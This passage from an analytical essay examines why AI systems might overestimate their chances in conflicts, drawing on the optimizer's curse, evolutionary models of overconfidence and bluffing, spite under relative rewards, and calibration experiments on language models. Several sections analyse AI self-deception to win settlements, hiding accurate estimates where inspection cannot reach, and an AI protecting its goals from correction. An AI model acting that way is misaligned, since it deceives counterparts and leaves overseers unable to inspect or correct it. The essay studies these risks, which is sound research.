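V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left-hand inequality holds because no plan is worth more than b, and the right-hand one holds because no plan has a higher estimate than c. The estimate of b is unbiased, so V_b − μ_b averages zero, and the agent's overestimate of its chosen plan, V_c − μ_c, must average zero or more.

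The overestimate is smaller when some plans are clearly better than others, but it declines more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. For three plans worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent overrates its choice by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first reported. If the plans are worth −2, 0 and 2, the agent picks the best one 92% of the time but still overrates its choice by 0.21.

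Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the agent believed about such plans before it analysed them. If the agent believes that plans are worth m on average and vary around m with standard deviation s, and its estimates have errors with standard deviation e, the revised estimate is

m + s²/(s² + e²) × (V − m)

For the ten equal plans, the correct prior has m = 0 and s = 0, so every revised estimate is 0 and the agent no longer overrates its choice. An agent that wrongly believed the plans varied with a standard deviation of 1 would only halve its estimates and would still overrate its choice by 0.77.

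The remedy also works when the plans differ in value. Suppose the true values of ten plans vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors in the estimates. The highest estimate now averages 2.18, but half of that is error, so the plan it belongs to is worth 1.09 on average.

| Prior the agent uses | What it expects | What it gets | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
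| Correct (average 0, spread 1) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Spread too wide (average 0, spread 3) | 1.96 | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| Average too high (average 1, spread 1) | 1.59 | 1.09 | 0.50 |

The agent picks the same plan in all four cases, because the revision doesn't change the order of the estimates. But the revision matters if the agent can settle instead of fighting. The agent without a prior would reject a sure 1.5 and fight, because it expects to get 2.18, while the agent with the correct prior would accept the offer.

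When some estimates are more reliable than others, the correction can also change which plan an agent chooses. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that recommends Smith and Winkler's remedy, imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box was labeled 50 and held 50 coins. The other nine held 45 coins each, but their estimates were very noisy, and the highest was 60. An agent that trusts the labels picks the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

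An agent can also overestimate the value of a fight when it has considered only one. Suppose attacking is really worth −1, the agent's estimate has a standard error of 1, and it attacks only if the estimate is positive. It will hold back 84% of the time, including every time it underestimates the value of attacking. When it does attack, it will have overestimated that value by about 1.53 on average, so it expects to gain about 0.5 but loses 1.

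The prior is hard to know. Ben-Haim asks where an agent is supposed to get it, and commenters on the post raised the same doubt. They disagreed about whether the problem would be milder for a superintelligence, since the world will always be more complicated than anyone's model of it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a statistical model is learned from randomized data, checked on a separate sample and accurate on past cases, but its best recommendation is worthless. The search for the best option leads to cases where data is scarce and the model's errors are large. An AI looking for the best way to win a conflict might similarly be drawn to unprecedented plans, because it has no past failures of such plans to learn from.

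Ben-Haim's alternative does not use a prior. The agent decides what result would be good enough, then picks the plan that can tolerate the largest error, relative to the uncertainty of its estimate, and still achieve that result. Suppose the agent needs at least 6. A plan estimated at 10 with an uncertainty of 4 can tolerate an error of (10 − 6)/4 = 1 unit of uncertainty, while a plan estimated at 8 with an uncertainty of 1 can tolerate 2 units. The agent therefore picks the second plan, despite its lower estimate. This avoids only part of the problem, because the agent still has to know how uncertain each estimate is.

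Language models already show the optimizer's curse when they try to improve themselves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models repeatedly write four new versions of their own instructions and keep the best one if it beat the current version on a set of test questions. Hu and Tang then measured the models' real accuracy on 600 other questions. With 16 test questions, the final instructions' score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than real accuracy. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were improvements.

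Hu and Tang also tested the remedy of shrinking the winners' measured advantage. On average, this brought it within 0.6 points of the real advantage, compared with an error of 5 points without shrinking. For rewrites that loops accepted in their first round, a statistical model with a prior from separate pilot runs predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 test questions, and the actual figure was 9.1. But the model was off by several points on individual tasks, and with 16 questions it predicted too large an overstatement for rewrites accepted in later rounds. Over whole runs, acceptance rules based on such priors also produced no better instructions than keeping whatever scored higher. A good prior can therefore correct an agent's expectations on average without making its choices much better.

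Another way to reduce the curse is to test the leading option again. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed number of noisy measurements to use in a simulated search for good candidates, such as proteins. Three models used most of them to retest candidates. In one setting, another model relied on single readings, and every model made a worse final choice than a simple scripted strategy. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) proposes that agents write down what they expect each change to do before testing it, so they can correct those beliefs afterwards.

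The optimizer's curse requires only noisy estimates and choosing the option with the highest one, so its conditions hold for any machine that plans by comparing options. It is probably the explanation in this section that applies most directly to a general AI. By itself, the curse makes an agent overrate the option it has chosen, but not its strength in general. However, choosing among agents by how well they expect to do can select overconfident ones in the same way.

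### Unequal costs of error

A smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast is annoying, but one that stays silent in a fire can be fatal. Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, applies this reasoning to the mind. If one kind of mistake was regularly worse for our ancestors than another, natural selection should have favoured people who made more of the less serious mistake, even if they made more mistakes overall.

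Suppose a false alarm costs F and a missed attack costs M. An agent that thinks an attack has probability p should raise the alarm when the expected cost of ignoring the danger, p × M, exceeds the expected cost of a needless alarm, (1 − p) × F. That gives

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the agent should raise the alarm whenever the probability of an attack is above 1%. At a probability of 2%, raising the alarm is the correct decision every time, even though 49 out of 50 alarms will be false.

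But the agent can accurately believe that the probability is 2% and still raise the alarm. Error management therefore explains why people jump at sticks that look like snakes, but doesn't fully explain why they would believe the sticks were snakes. Perhaps the human brain connects belief and action so closely that evolution could most easily change the action by changing the belief.

Developers can build the same connection into a machine by accident, because they often train systems with unequal penalties for different errors. If a warning system can only answer "attack" or "no attack", and training penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, it will learn to answer "attack" even when an attack is unlikely. A commander or another AI that treats this answer as the system's best guess will then misperceive the threat. Developers could avoid this by having the system report a probability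 and setting the alarm threshold separately, provided that training also rewards accurate probabilities. Rewarding only the system's actions would not specifically train it to make accurate estimates.

The harm an error does can also change. During a crisis, a false alarm is no longer a minor error if the rival sees the response and takes it for preparation to attack. A threshold that worked well in training would then cause the kind of mistake it was meant to prevent.

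### Competition for a prize

Competition might reward overconfidence directly. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) presents a mathematical model in which agents that overrate their strength outcompete agents that judge it correctly.

Two agents meet over a prize worth r. Each one compares its own strength with its estimate of the other's and claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger. If only one claims, it takes the prize for free. If both claim, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one wins the prize. An agent's average payoff is therefore

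P(wins a fight) × (r − c) − P(loses a fight) × c + P(only claimant) × r

In the simplest version, each agent misjudges its rival's strength by a fixed amount ε, too high half the time and too low the other half. It judges its own strength with a bias k, which is positive for an overconfident agent. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population by reproduction or imitation.

A numerical example shows why overconfidence can be an advantage. Suppose an agent has strength 10, perception errors are always 2 points, and its rivals are unbiased. If the agent is also unbiased, it sees a rival of strength 9 as either 11 or 7, so half the time it doesn't claim a prize it could have won. An overconfident agent that rates itself at 12 always claims. The rival claims half the time, so always claiming earns r − c/2 on average, where r is the value of the prize and c is the loss from a conflict.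 Claiming half the time earns half as much, so overconfidence gains r/2 − c/4.

Overconfidence hurts an agent against stronger rivals. Facing a rival of strength 13, the unbiased agent sees a strength of 15 or 11 and never claims. The overconfident agent claims whenever it sees 11. Since this rival always claims, the overconfident agent ends up in a fight half the time and loses, at an average cost of c/2. If both kinds of rival are equally common, overconfidence is the better strategy when r/2 − c/4 is greater than c/2, or when the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of fighting.

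Johnson and Fowler derive the same threshold for the simple model. Above r/c = 3/2, the only stable population consists of agents that overrate themselves by exactly ε. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident agents can be stable, and so can an unbiased population if perception errors are small. Below 1/3, one possible outcome is that everyone is underconfident. When errors follow a normal distribution, selection favors overconfidence above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence below it, and unbiased agents are stable only exactly at the threshold. If a fight harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser, the threshold falls to about 0.45.

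Larger errors in perception produce larger biases, toward either overconfidence or fear. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect these biases to be extreme when people face unfamiliar enemies or new technologies, where a mistake may be especially dangerous. A general AI would be in the same kind of situation if it faced a rival unlike any it had met.

The main objection is that the bias makes up for a crude decision rule. The agents claim whenever they think they are stronger, regardless of the value of the prize (r) or the harm a fight would do them (c). An agent with accurate beliefs about itself would behave exactly like the overconfident agent, and earn the same, if it claimed whenever its rival looked less than 2 points stronger. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that the biased agents behave as if they had weighed the risks, and they argue that evolution may have favored overconfidence as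 a shortcut that takes less effort than the calculation. This argument is much weaker for a machine that can compare r with c using almost no computation.

The agents in the model also cannot bargain, divide the prize or exchange information about their strength, so the model doesn't test whether overconfidence would still benefit an agent if it prevented settlements. Overconfidence that benefits one agent can also be bad for all of them. In the example, unbiased agents of strength 10 and 9 fight a quarter of the time. If both overrate themselves by 2 points, they fight half the time over the same prize.

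Johnson and Fowler say that their model applies to anything that changes by trial and error, imitation or learning, which would include AI systems trained against one another. But reinforcement learning can teach a system to make bolder claims without changing its estimate of its own strength. An experimenter could distinguish an inflated belief from a bold policy by asking the system to rate its strength in a contest where it gains nothing, or on behalf of somebody else. An inflated belief should still appear in those ratings, while a bold policy that depends on the prize should not. This matters because developers could change a policy by changing the payoffs, but an inflated belief would affect every other decision that uses it.

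### Persuading others

Rivals in Johnson and Fowler's model cannot see how confident an agent is, so an agent gains nothing by appearing confident. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, studied a model in which agents can also bluff. They found that overconfidence and bluffing can both spread, sometimes in the same individuals. They regard bluffing as risky but clearly useful, and overconfidence as a form of self-deception that may harm the agent.

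William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Trivers had earlier described this as "hiding the truth from yourself to hide it more deeply from others", a phrase Johnson and Fowler quote. A liar has to remember the truth while telling a different story, and nervousness or effort may give her away. If she believes the story, she has nothing to hide, and people may also punish her less when they find out it was false.

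The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in 2019 in two experiments with 688 participants. After the participants had done a difficult mental task, the experimenters told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had performed well. In private, these participants then rated their own performance significantly more highly than the others. The chance to earn money gave them no information about how well they had done, so the difference cannot be a rational response to new evidence.

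The experimenters also gave participants partly random feedback. Those who happened to receive better news became more confident and then did better at persuading people. This is good evidence that confidence persuades, but weaker evidence that self-deception works by hiding lies, because someone given misleadingly good feedback isn't lying when she repeats it. A short experiment also can't show that people evolved to deceive themselves for this purpose.

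A machine that communicates in text shows no physical signs of lying, such as blushing, and it can write a false sentence as easily as a true one. If no one inspected its thinking, it would therefore gain little from believing its own exaggerations. But people can read the reasoning that some AI systems write out before answering, and researchers can look for traces of a belief in a model's internal activity. Such inspection could remove the pressure towards self-deception or create it, depending on what the inspectors can see.

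Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning a contest and would get a better settlement if its rival thought the chance was 70%. If the rival can inspect the AI's estimate but not the evidence behind it, the AI can't bluff, but it would gain from sincerely believing 70%. If the rival can also check the evidence and how the AI weighed it, the rival will see the mistake and won't think the AI is stronger than it is. The mistake might still bring a better settlement, though, because an AI that sincerely believes its chance is 70% may refuse an offer based on 50%.

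Training could create the same incentive without any rival. If developers reward a model for persuading people and penalize it whenever its statements differ from its internal estimates, the model can satisfy both demands by changing its estimates to match its claims. Penalizing inaccurate estimates on questions with known answers would discourage this, but the most important questions, such as who would win a war, may not have known answers. This is an argument about incentives. There is separate evidence of motivated reasoning in trained models, but it doesn't show that inspecting their internal estimates caused it.

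AI systems could inspect one another very thoroughly. Clifton suggests that general AIs might make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report back only the information needed to reach an agreement. This would remove the advantage of self-deception only if the copies examined how each system formed its beliefs as well as what it believes. A system might also resort to ordinary deception by keeping an accurate estimate for its own use where the inspection doesn't reach.

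### Rewarding relative performance

Competition can also change an agent's goals. Clifton points out that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its position by harming the others, even if it ends up somewhat worse off itself. Biologists have proposed similar pressures to explain the evolution of spite.

Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. If training rewards its own score, the attack costs it 1 and it will learn not to attack. If training rewards the difference between its score and its rival's, the attack earns −1 + 3 = 2. In a larger group, where the reward is an agent's score minus the average of the others' scores, harming one of n − 1 rivals earns

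−1 + 3/(n − 1)

The attacker's net gain is positive with two or three agents, zero with four and negative with more, because most of the benefit then goes to the other rivals. Relative scoring is therefore most likely to encourage attacks on rivals when a few agents compete closely.

Agents must also be able to hurt one another. Chatbot developers commonly have raters compare two answers to the same question, which is a kind of relative scoring, but one answer can't make the other worse. Agents can hurt one another when they are trained to compete for territory or money in a shared environment. Even then, an agent might learn to harm a rival only when doing so improves its ranking, and stop once the scoring ends. Spite would mean continuing to value the rival's loss for its own sake.

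According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), it is largely unknown whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. The paper reports an experiment on a related kind of selection, in which groups of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents played a cooperation game over several generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents continued to cooperate about 80 to 90% of the time, GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time. Those models are now old, and the experiment did not compare relative with absolute rewards, but it suggests that the same selection pressure can have different effects on models with different starting tendencies.

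Spite is a preference that can lead to conflict even when an agent's beliefs are all accurate. Like the union's AI that counted the firm's strike losses as gains, a spiteful agent will reject settlements that an ordinary agent would accept. Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to care only about harming another, but milder spite also leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. An overconfident agent might settle if shown its real chance of winning. A spiteful agent may already know its chances, and better information about how much the war would hurt its rival could make it more eager to fight.

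## Whether a more capable AI would correct its own biases

A sufficiently capable AI might find and remove its own biases, whatever their source. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made an influential argument for this in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expects advanced AI systems of any design to have certain tendencies, which he calls drives, unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves and to make their actions approximate rational economic behaviour.

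### The argument for self-correction

The argument starts from the premise that a biased agent does worse by its own standards than it would without the bias. A capable agent has good reason to study how it works, so it can notice this. It can also change itself, since it is a program. An agent that wants to reach its goals will therefore remove the bias, whatever those goals are.

In a talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), Omohundro said that self-improving systems would become the same kind of rational agent whatever their starting design, including neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers. He argued that self-improvement removes irrationalities and other weaknesses that expose a system to loss. The companion paper, Omohundro (2007), *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, traces this kind of agent to John von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

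A standard example of such a weakness is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If it holds a banana, it will pay a cent to swap it for an apple, another cent to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. It then has a banana again and three cents less, and a trader can repeat the cycle. An agent that gives each outcome a fixed value and maximises the expected value of its choices can't lose money in this way.

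Overconfidence is a different kind of weakness because it can lose an agent money without creating a contradiction in its preferences that would reveal the error. Suppose an agent believes it has an 80% chance of winning a contest when its real chance is 60%. It will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it wins, and at that price it loses 20 cents on average. Each purchase looks fair to the agent, and it wins more often than it loses. The models that accepted programming contracts for Barkan and colleagues were in a similar position. They chose almost rationally given their estimates but still took on too much work that they couldn't do. Omohundro's argument therefore applies more directly to errors of choice than to errors of belief, such as overrating one's chances in a war.

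Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 5*, consider the weak version of Omohundro's thesis, that an AI could develop these drives, nearly certain. They think the strong version, that it very likely would, needs further assumptions. One of their reasons is that people, who are also agents with goals, often make little effort to become more rational, and some avoid it on principle. A commenter replied that giving up some rationality for pleasure is no counterexample, because rationality is only a means to other ends, and people give it up for the same reason that they spend money on holidays. The reply is fair, but it weakens the prediction, because an agent that values rationality only as a means will keep any bias whose removal would set back its goals more than the bias does.

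### What the bias costs the agent

A weakness that others could exploit in theory may do little harm in practice. Armstrong and colleagues point out that people buy needless extended warranties but rarely fall for the same blatant trick repeatedly. An AI that lost only small amounts would have little reason to change. The pressure to change is strongest among competitors who look for each other's weaknesses, and it may be weak in a group whose members have agreed to put cohesion ahead of individual rationality.

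A false belief also does no harm unless it changes a decision. The agent with the 100 tasks lost money on its inflated estimate only because a failure cost five times what a success earned. If the two amounts had been equal, any task with a chance of success above 50% would have been worth accepting, and an accurate estimate of 70% would have led to the same choices. An AI could work for years on tasks where failure does little damage, and its overconfidence might first cause harm in a conflict.

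Some biases may benefit the agent, as when it wins a better settlement because it believes its own exaggerated claims. Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect an agent to correct these biases.

### Longer thinking

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can override. Many recent language models, called "reasoning models", write out a line of thought before they answer. If this works as deliberation does in people, these models should become less biased as they reason for longer.

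Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short management decisions from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a control version and a version with a biasing detail, such as an irrelevant number. Seven models from four families chose answers on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan asked them each question ten times at each setting, which took 12,350 calls. As in the anchoring test by Itzhak and colleagues, the bias score is the scaled difference between the average answers to the two versions. A positive score means a shift in the direction psychologists expect of people. For example, a move from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-option scale scores 0.2 if it is in the expected direction.

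The reasoning models' bias scores were on average 0.031 higher in absolute value than those of comparable models that answered immediately. Typical scores were between 0.24 and 0.30. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .157), so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes bias worse. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so if reasoning reduced bias on these questions at all, it probably reduced it very little.

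Bias also did not reliably fall within any model as it thought longer. This part of the experiment covers a narrow range of thinking lengths, because the models largely ignored the limits Kraishan requested, which went up to 8,192 tokens, or word fragments. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620, and even the longest averages for a single question were about 3,400. The results therefore don't show whether bias would fall in a system that thinks about one decision for hours.

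The direction of the biases was more surprising.

| Bias | The error in people | Average score | p-value, corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | +0.163 | .037 |
| Framing | Choices change when gains are described as losses | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.586 | .256 |
| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | .227 |
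| Escalation of commitment | People persist because of what they have already spent | −0.070 | .197 |
| Availability | Events that come easily to mind seem more likely | −0.035 | .256 |

Only anchoring ran in the human direction. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation averaged the opposite way in all seven models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply pick up people's biases from text and keep them, since a copied bias should point the same way as the original. Human data could still matter. Kraishan suggests that later training may have pushed the models past neutral. Human text also contains many warnings about framing and sunk costs, and a model could learn to overreact to them. A developer who tests a model only for the human bias would miss an equally large error in the opposite direction.

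The large number of calls makes these averages look more certain than they are, because asking the same question ten times shows only how a model answers that question. Measuring how it handles the bias in general requires different questions. With five questions, an average must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with about 2 in a large sample. Only anchoring and framing are significant after correction for six tests. Results varied so much across the five loss-aversion questions that the interval for that bias runs from −0.914 to +0.031.

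Another doubt is that the loss-aversion questions count some correct reasoning as bias. Kraishan notes that an agent that simply maximised expected value would also get a negative score on them, so a model that reasoned its way to better answers would look more biased. This could hide a benefit of thinking on those five questions, but it would not explain why more thinking also made no difference on the anchoring questions. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before they answered did lower anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but only by 0.015 on average, which narrowly missed significance (p = .057).

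### More capable models

Greater capability might still bring better self-knowledge. In the first of three experiments on this question, Barkan and colleagues had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose in the Claude family, but the GPT and Llama families showed no trend. Most models predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, but this ability seemed to improve with capability only in the Claude family. If capability alone improved calibration, all three families should have improved. A difference in how Anthropic trained the Claude models is a likelier explanation, although the experiment can't identify what that difference was.

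In the second experiment, the series of nine contracts, models responded differently to their own failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions and continued to earn roughly nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned much more, though they became only slightly better, if at all, at telling good contracts from bad ones.

They could do this because even a poor sense of which tasks are hard helps a cautious agent. Suppose half the contracts are solvable, and a model is highly confident about 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the others. It earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract, but if it accepts only those it is highly confident about, it earns 0.5 × $1 × 0.7 − 0.5 × $1 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract offered, without learning anything new about the tasks.

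This is the best evidence in the study that a model can correct its behaviour, but the models were told that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more careful afterwards. A general AI in an unfamiliar conflict would have to work that out itself. General capability also did not reliably predict which models would learn, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

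In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks, with up to 70 actions per task, and estimated their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but they also gained it slowly on tasks they didn't. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The four reasoning set-ups did no better than the rest. The Claude family's falling overconfidence on short tasks therefore didn't carry over to long ones, which are more like a military campaign.

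### Checking its own work

An agent that cannot predict whether it will succeed might still recognise a failure when it sees one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. Another copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished code. In another version, they told the copy reading the code to look for bugs before estimating.

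| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate on review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Some overestimation on hard tasks is reasonable for an agent that doesn't know how hard they are. But the reviewers had the finished code in front of them, and they were, if anything, slightly worse at telling successes from failures than the copies that had seen only the task. The difference appeared in all three models, though it was small enough to be chance in each. In one case, a model gave a task a 45% chance because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible piece of code, it raised its estimate to 82%, and the code failed. (The reviewers could read files but not run tests, so they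 lacked the most useful check.)

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. In another case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working, but it failed. A reviewer told to find problems had noticed that a later step would discard the new information, and had given the fix a 25% chance.

However, the instruction may only have made some models less confident overall, not better at distinguishing successful code from failed code. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence by 11 percentage points on successful code and 12 on failed code, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked about as well. Gemini's average confidence fell by 5 points on successful code and 18 on failed code, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failed code suggest that Gemini and Claude found real faults, but with only 100 tasks, neither difference is statistically reliable.

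Doubt is not much use without better information. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of the chance of success at three points during each attempt, Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%. It passed the true success rate of 27% along the way, so the model would have looked well calibrated to anyone who checked only then. But its confidence fell almost as much on tasks it failed as on tasks it solved.

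Second opinions from other models did not solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs in the finished code, they agreed in 44% of cases, but 38% of those shared judgments were right. Different models can therefore make the same error, as copies of one general would.

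Somebody also had to tell the agents to look for bugs, whereas Omohundro's argument requires an agent that looks for its faults unprompted. Even a direct warning may not help. Huang and colleagues gave three older models instructions meant to counteract particular biases. The instructions greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list, but for errors of judgment such as anchoring, they lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

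A self-test could also miss a bias that appears only in use. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases in eight older models, first with a single question and then after a user's message. Even a neutral message increased the average size of the biases in seven of the models. The average rose from 0.350 to 0.436 in the smallest Llama model but fell from 0.393 to 0.293 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the user's message was biased, the only bias that grew in all eight models was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long plans will take. An AI that tested itself on isolated questions would have underestimated how optimistic it became after such a message.

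An overconfident agent may also see little point in auditing its own judgment. Suppose an audit would use 10 units of resources and save 50 if the agent is biased. The agent is in fact biased, so the audit is worthwhile. But if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is biased, it expects the audit to save only 5 units and doesn't do it.

### Newer models

More capable models have replaced the newest ones in these experiments, which date from late 2025, so the exact gaps between confidence and success probably no longer apply. But a smaller gap on the same tasks would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. If a later model's average confidence were still 77% and it solved 77% of the tasks, it would be perfectly calibrated on average with no better self-knowledge than Gemini 3 Pro. A fair comparison needs tasks that the new model fails about half the time, such as the ones Barkan and colleagues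 chose for their contracts.

The Claude trend is a reason to expect some improvement, but Kaddour and colleagues saw no clear relation between capability and overconfidence in their three models, and they consider the effect of scale an open question. Their broader result, that a model reviewing its own work tends to accept what looks plausible, is more likely to hold for stronger models than any particular percentage is, because stronger models also make more plausible mistakes.

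### Changing itself

An AI that found a bias in itself and wanted to remove it would be careful, according to Omohundro (2024), a Polish reprint of the 2008 paper. A bad modification could stop the system from working, or alter its internal description of its goals so that it no longer pursued them. Either would be a catastrophe from the system's present point of view, so it would study a change closely before making it.

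Armstrong and colleagues think this caution could prevent the change altogether. An agent that maximises a precise measure of value will sacrifice anything the measure leaves out. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values could therefore decide that becoming "rational" is too dangerous. This objection applies most strongly to a complete redesign, because correcting a single inflated estimate puts much less at risk.

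Some evidence suggests that such limited corrections are possible. Huang and colleagues found patterns in the internal activity of language models that distinguished biased prompts from unbiased ones. Weakening these patterns while the models ran reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. Llama's scores on tests of other abilities barely fell, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted its errors of judgment. The researchers made these changes from outside, with full access to the models. An AI whose developers did not let it edit its own workings could correct itself only through its reasoning or with outside tools.

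Omohundro argues that almost all systems will protect their goals from change, and this would include conflict-prone preferences. The union's AI, which mistook the negotiator's error for spite and adopted that spite itself, would therefore try to keep it, and a more capable version would act on it more effectively.

### Learning from outcomes

The most reliable way to find overconfidence is to compare predictions with results. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) recorded how sure a model was of each word as it worked through a task, summarised the record in 48 numbers, and fitted a simple formula that turned these numbers into a chance of success. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, the formula reduced the average gap between the models' stated confidence and their success rate from about 66 percentage points to 3.

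The strongest practical case for self-correction is that a capable AI could apply the same method to itself. But the method requires known outcomes, which Zhang and colleagues describe as scarce and expensive even for ordinary tasks. It also corrects the average more than individual judgments. Given one random success and one random failure, guessing by chance would identify which is which half the time. On HLE, guessing from the models' own confidence was right 61% of the time, and the formula raised this only to 64%.

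The kind of feedback also affects whether training makes an AI less overconfident. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave a small Qwen model either a search engine or a program that runs code, and measured its confidence on questions that it got wrong with and without the tool. After training with the search engine, its confidence in wrong answers to one set of questions rose from 88% to 95%, although it also answered more questions correctly. After training with the code program, its confidence in wrong answers to competition mathematics fell from 97% to 87%. Running code can show that an answer is wrong, while a search usually finds something that seems to support it. An AI preparing for war could search many reports but would have few ways to test its conclusions in advance.

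Developers can also train for calibration directly. One of the rewards that Xuan and colleagues describe gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then subtracts

(q − result)²

where q is the stated confidence and the result is 1 or 0. An agent that is right 70% of the time and says so loses 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. If it says 90%, it loses 0.25. Honest confidence therefore earns the most, as it did under Moore and Healy's payments to students. Rewards of this general kind reduced calibration error by up to 68% compared with other methods, with little loss of accuracy. But the developers supplied the correct answers and chose to reward calibration, so the result shows that people can correct a model, which is a different thing from a model correcting itself.

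Wars provide very little of this feedback. Suppose an agent gives itself an 80% chance in each war and really has 60%. A defeat is twice as likely if the agent is overconfident (40%) as it would be if the agent were right (20%), so each defeat doubles the odds that it is overconfident. Each victory multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises with each war by

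0.6 × ln 0.75 + 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.105

An agent that initially sees a 50% chance that it is overconfident needs about 29 wars to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is. An agent that initially sees only a 1% chance needs about 73, and its first defeat raises its estimate of that chance to only 2%. These figures assume that the wars are alike and independent, which real wars are not.

An agent also sees only the results of the wars it fights. In the contract experiment, a model that declined a contract never found out whether it would have succeeded. An agent that is too timid can therefore stay timid indefinitely, while an overconfident one gets evidence of its error only by fighting.

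A more capable AI could look for other ways to test its predictions about war. Past wars are a poor test for a language model, because it has usually read how they ended. Simulated wars are plentiful, but if the AI builds the simulator, it may build in its own optimistic assumptions. Frequent events such as negotiations and small disputes are better tests, provided that calibration learned on them carries over to rarer and larger events. There is some evidence that calibration carries over to new settings. The agents that Xuan and colleagues trained on a local collection of documents were also better calibrated on the open web, and a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted on several kinds of task worked well on a new kind. However, all of those tasks had a definite answer, and none had an opponent trying to make the prediction fail.

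## Motivated reasoning in AI systems

Feedback corrects an agent only if the agent weighs it fairly. An AI that blamed every defeat on bad luck could stay overconfident no matter how many wars it fought. People often explain away unwelcome evidence like this because they want to reach a particular conclusion. In an AI, something other than a wish would have to cause the bias.

### A test for motives

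Several things could act as a motive in an AI system. Training may have rewarded one conclusion over another, the system's instructions may give it a side to represent, or a prompt may hint at the answer somebody wants. None of these has to involve a feeling. They matter to an opponent only if they change how the system treats evidence.

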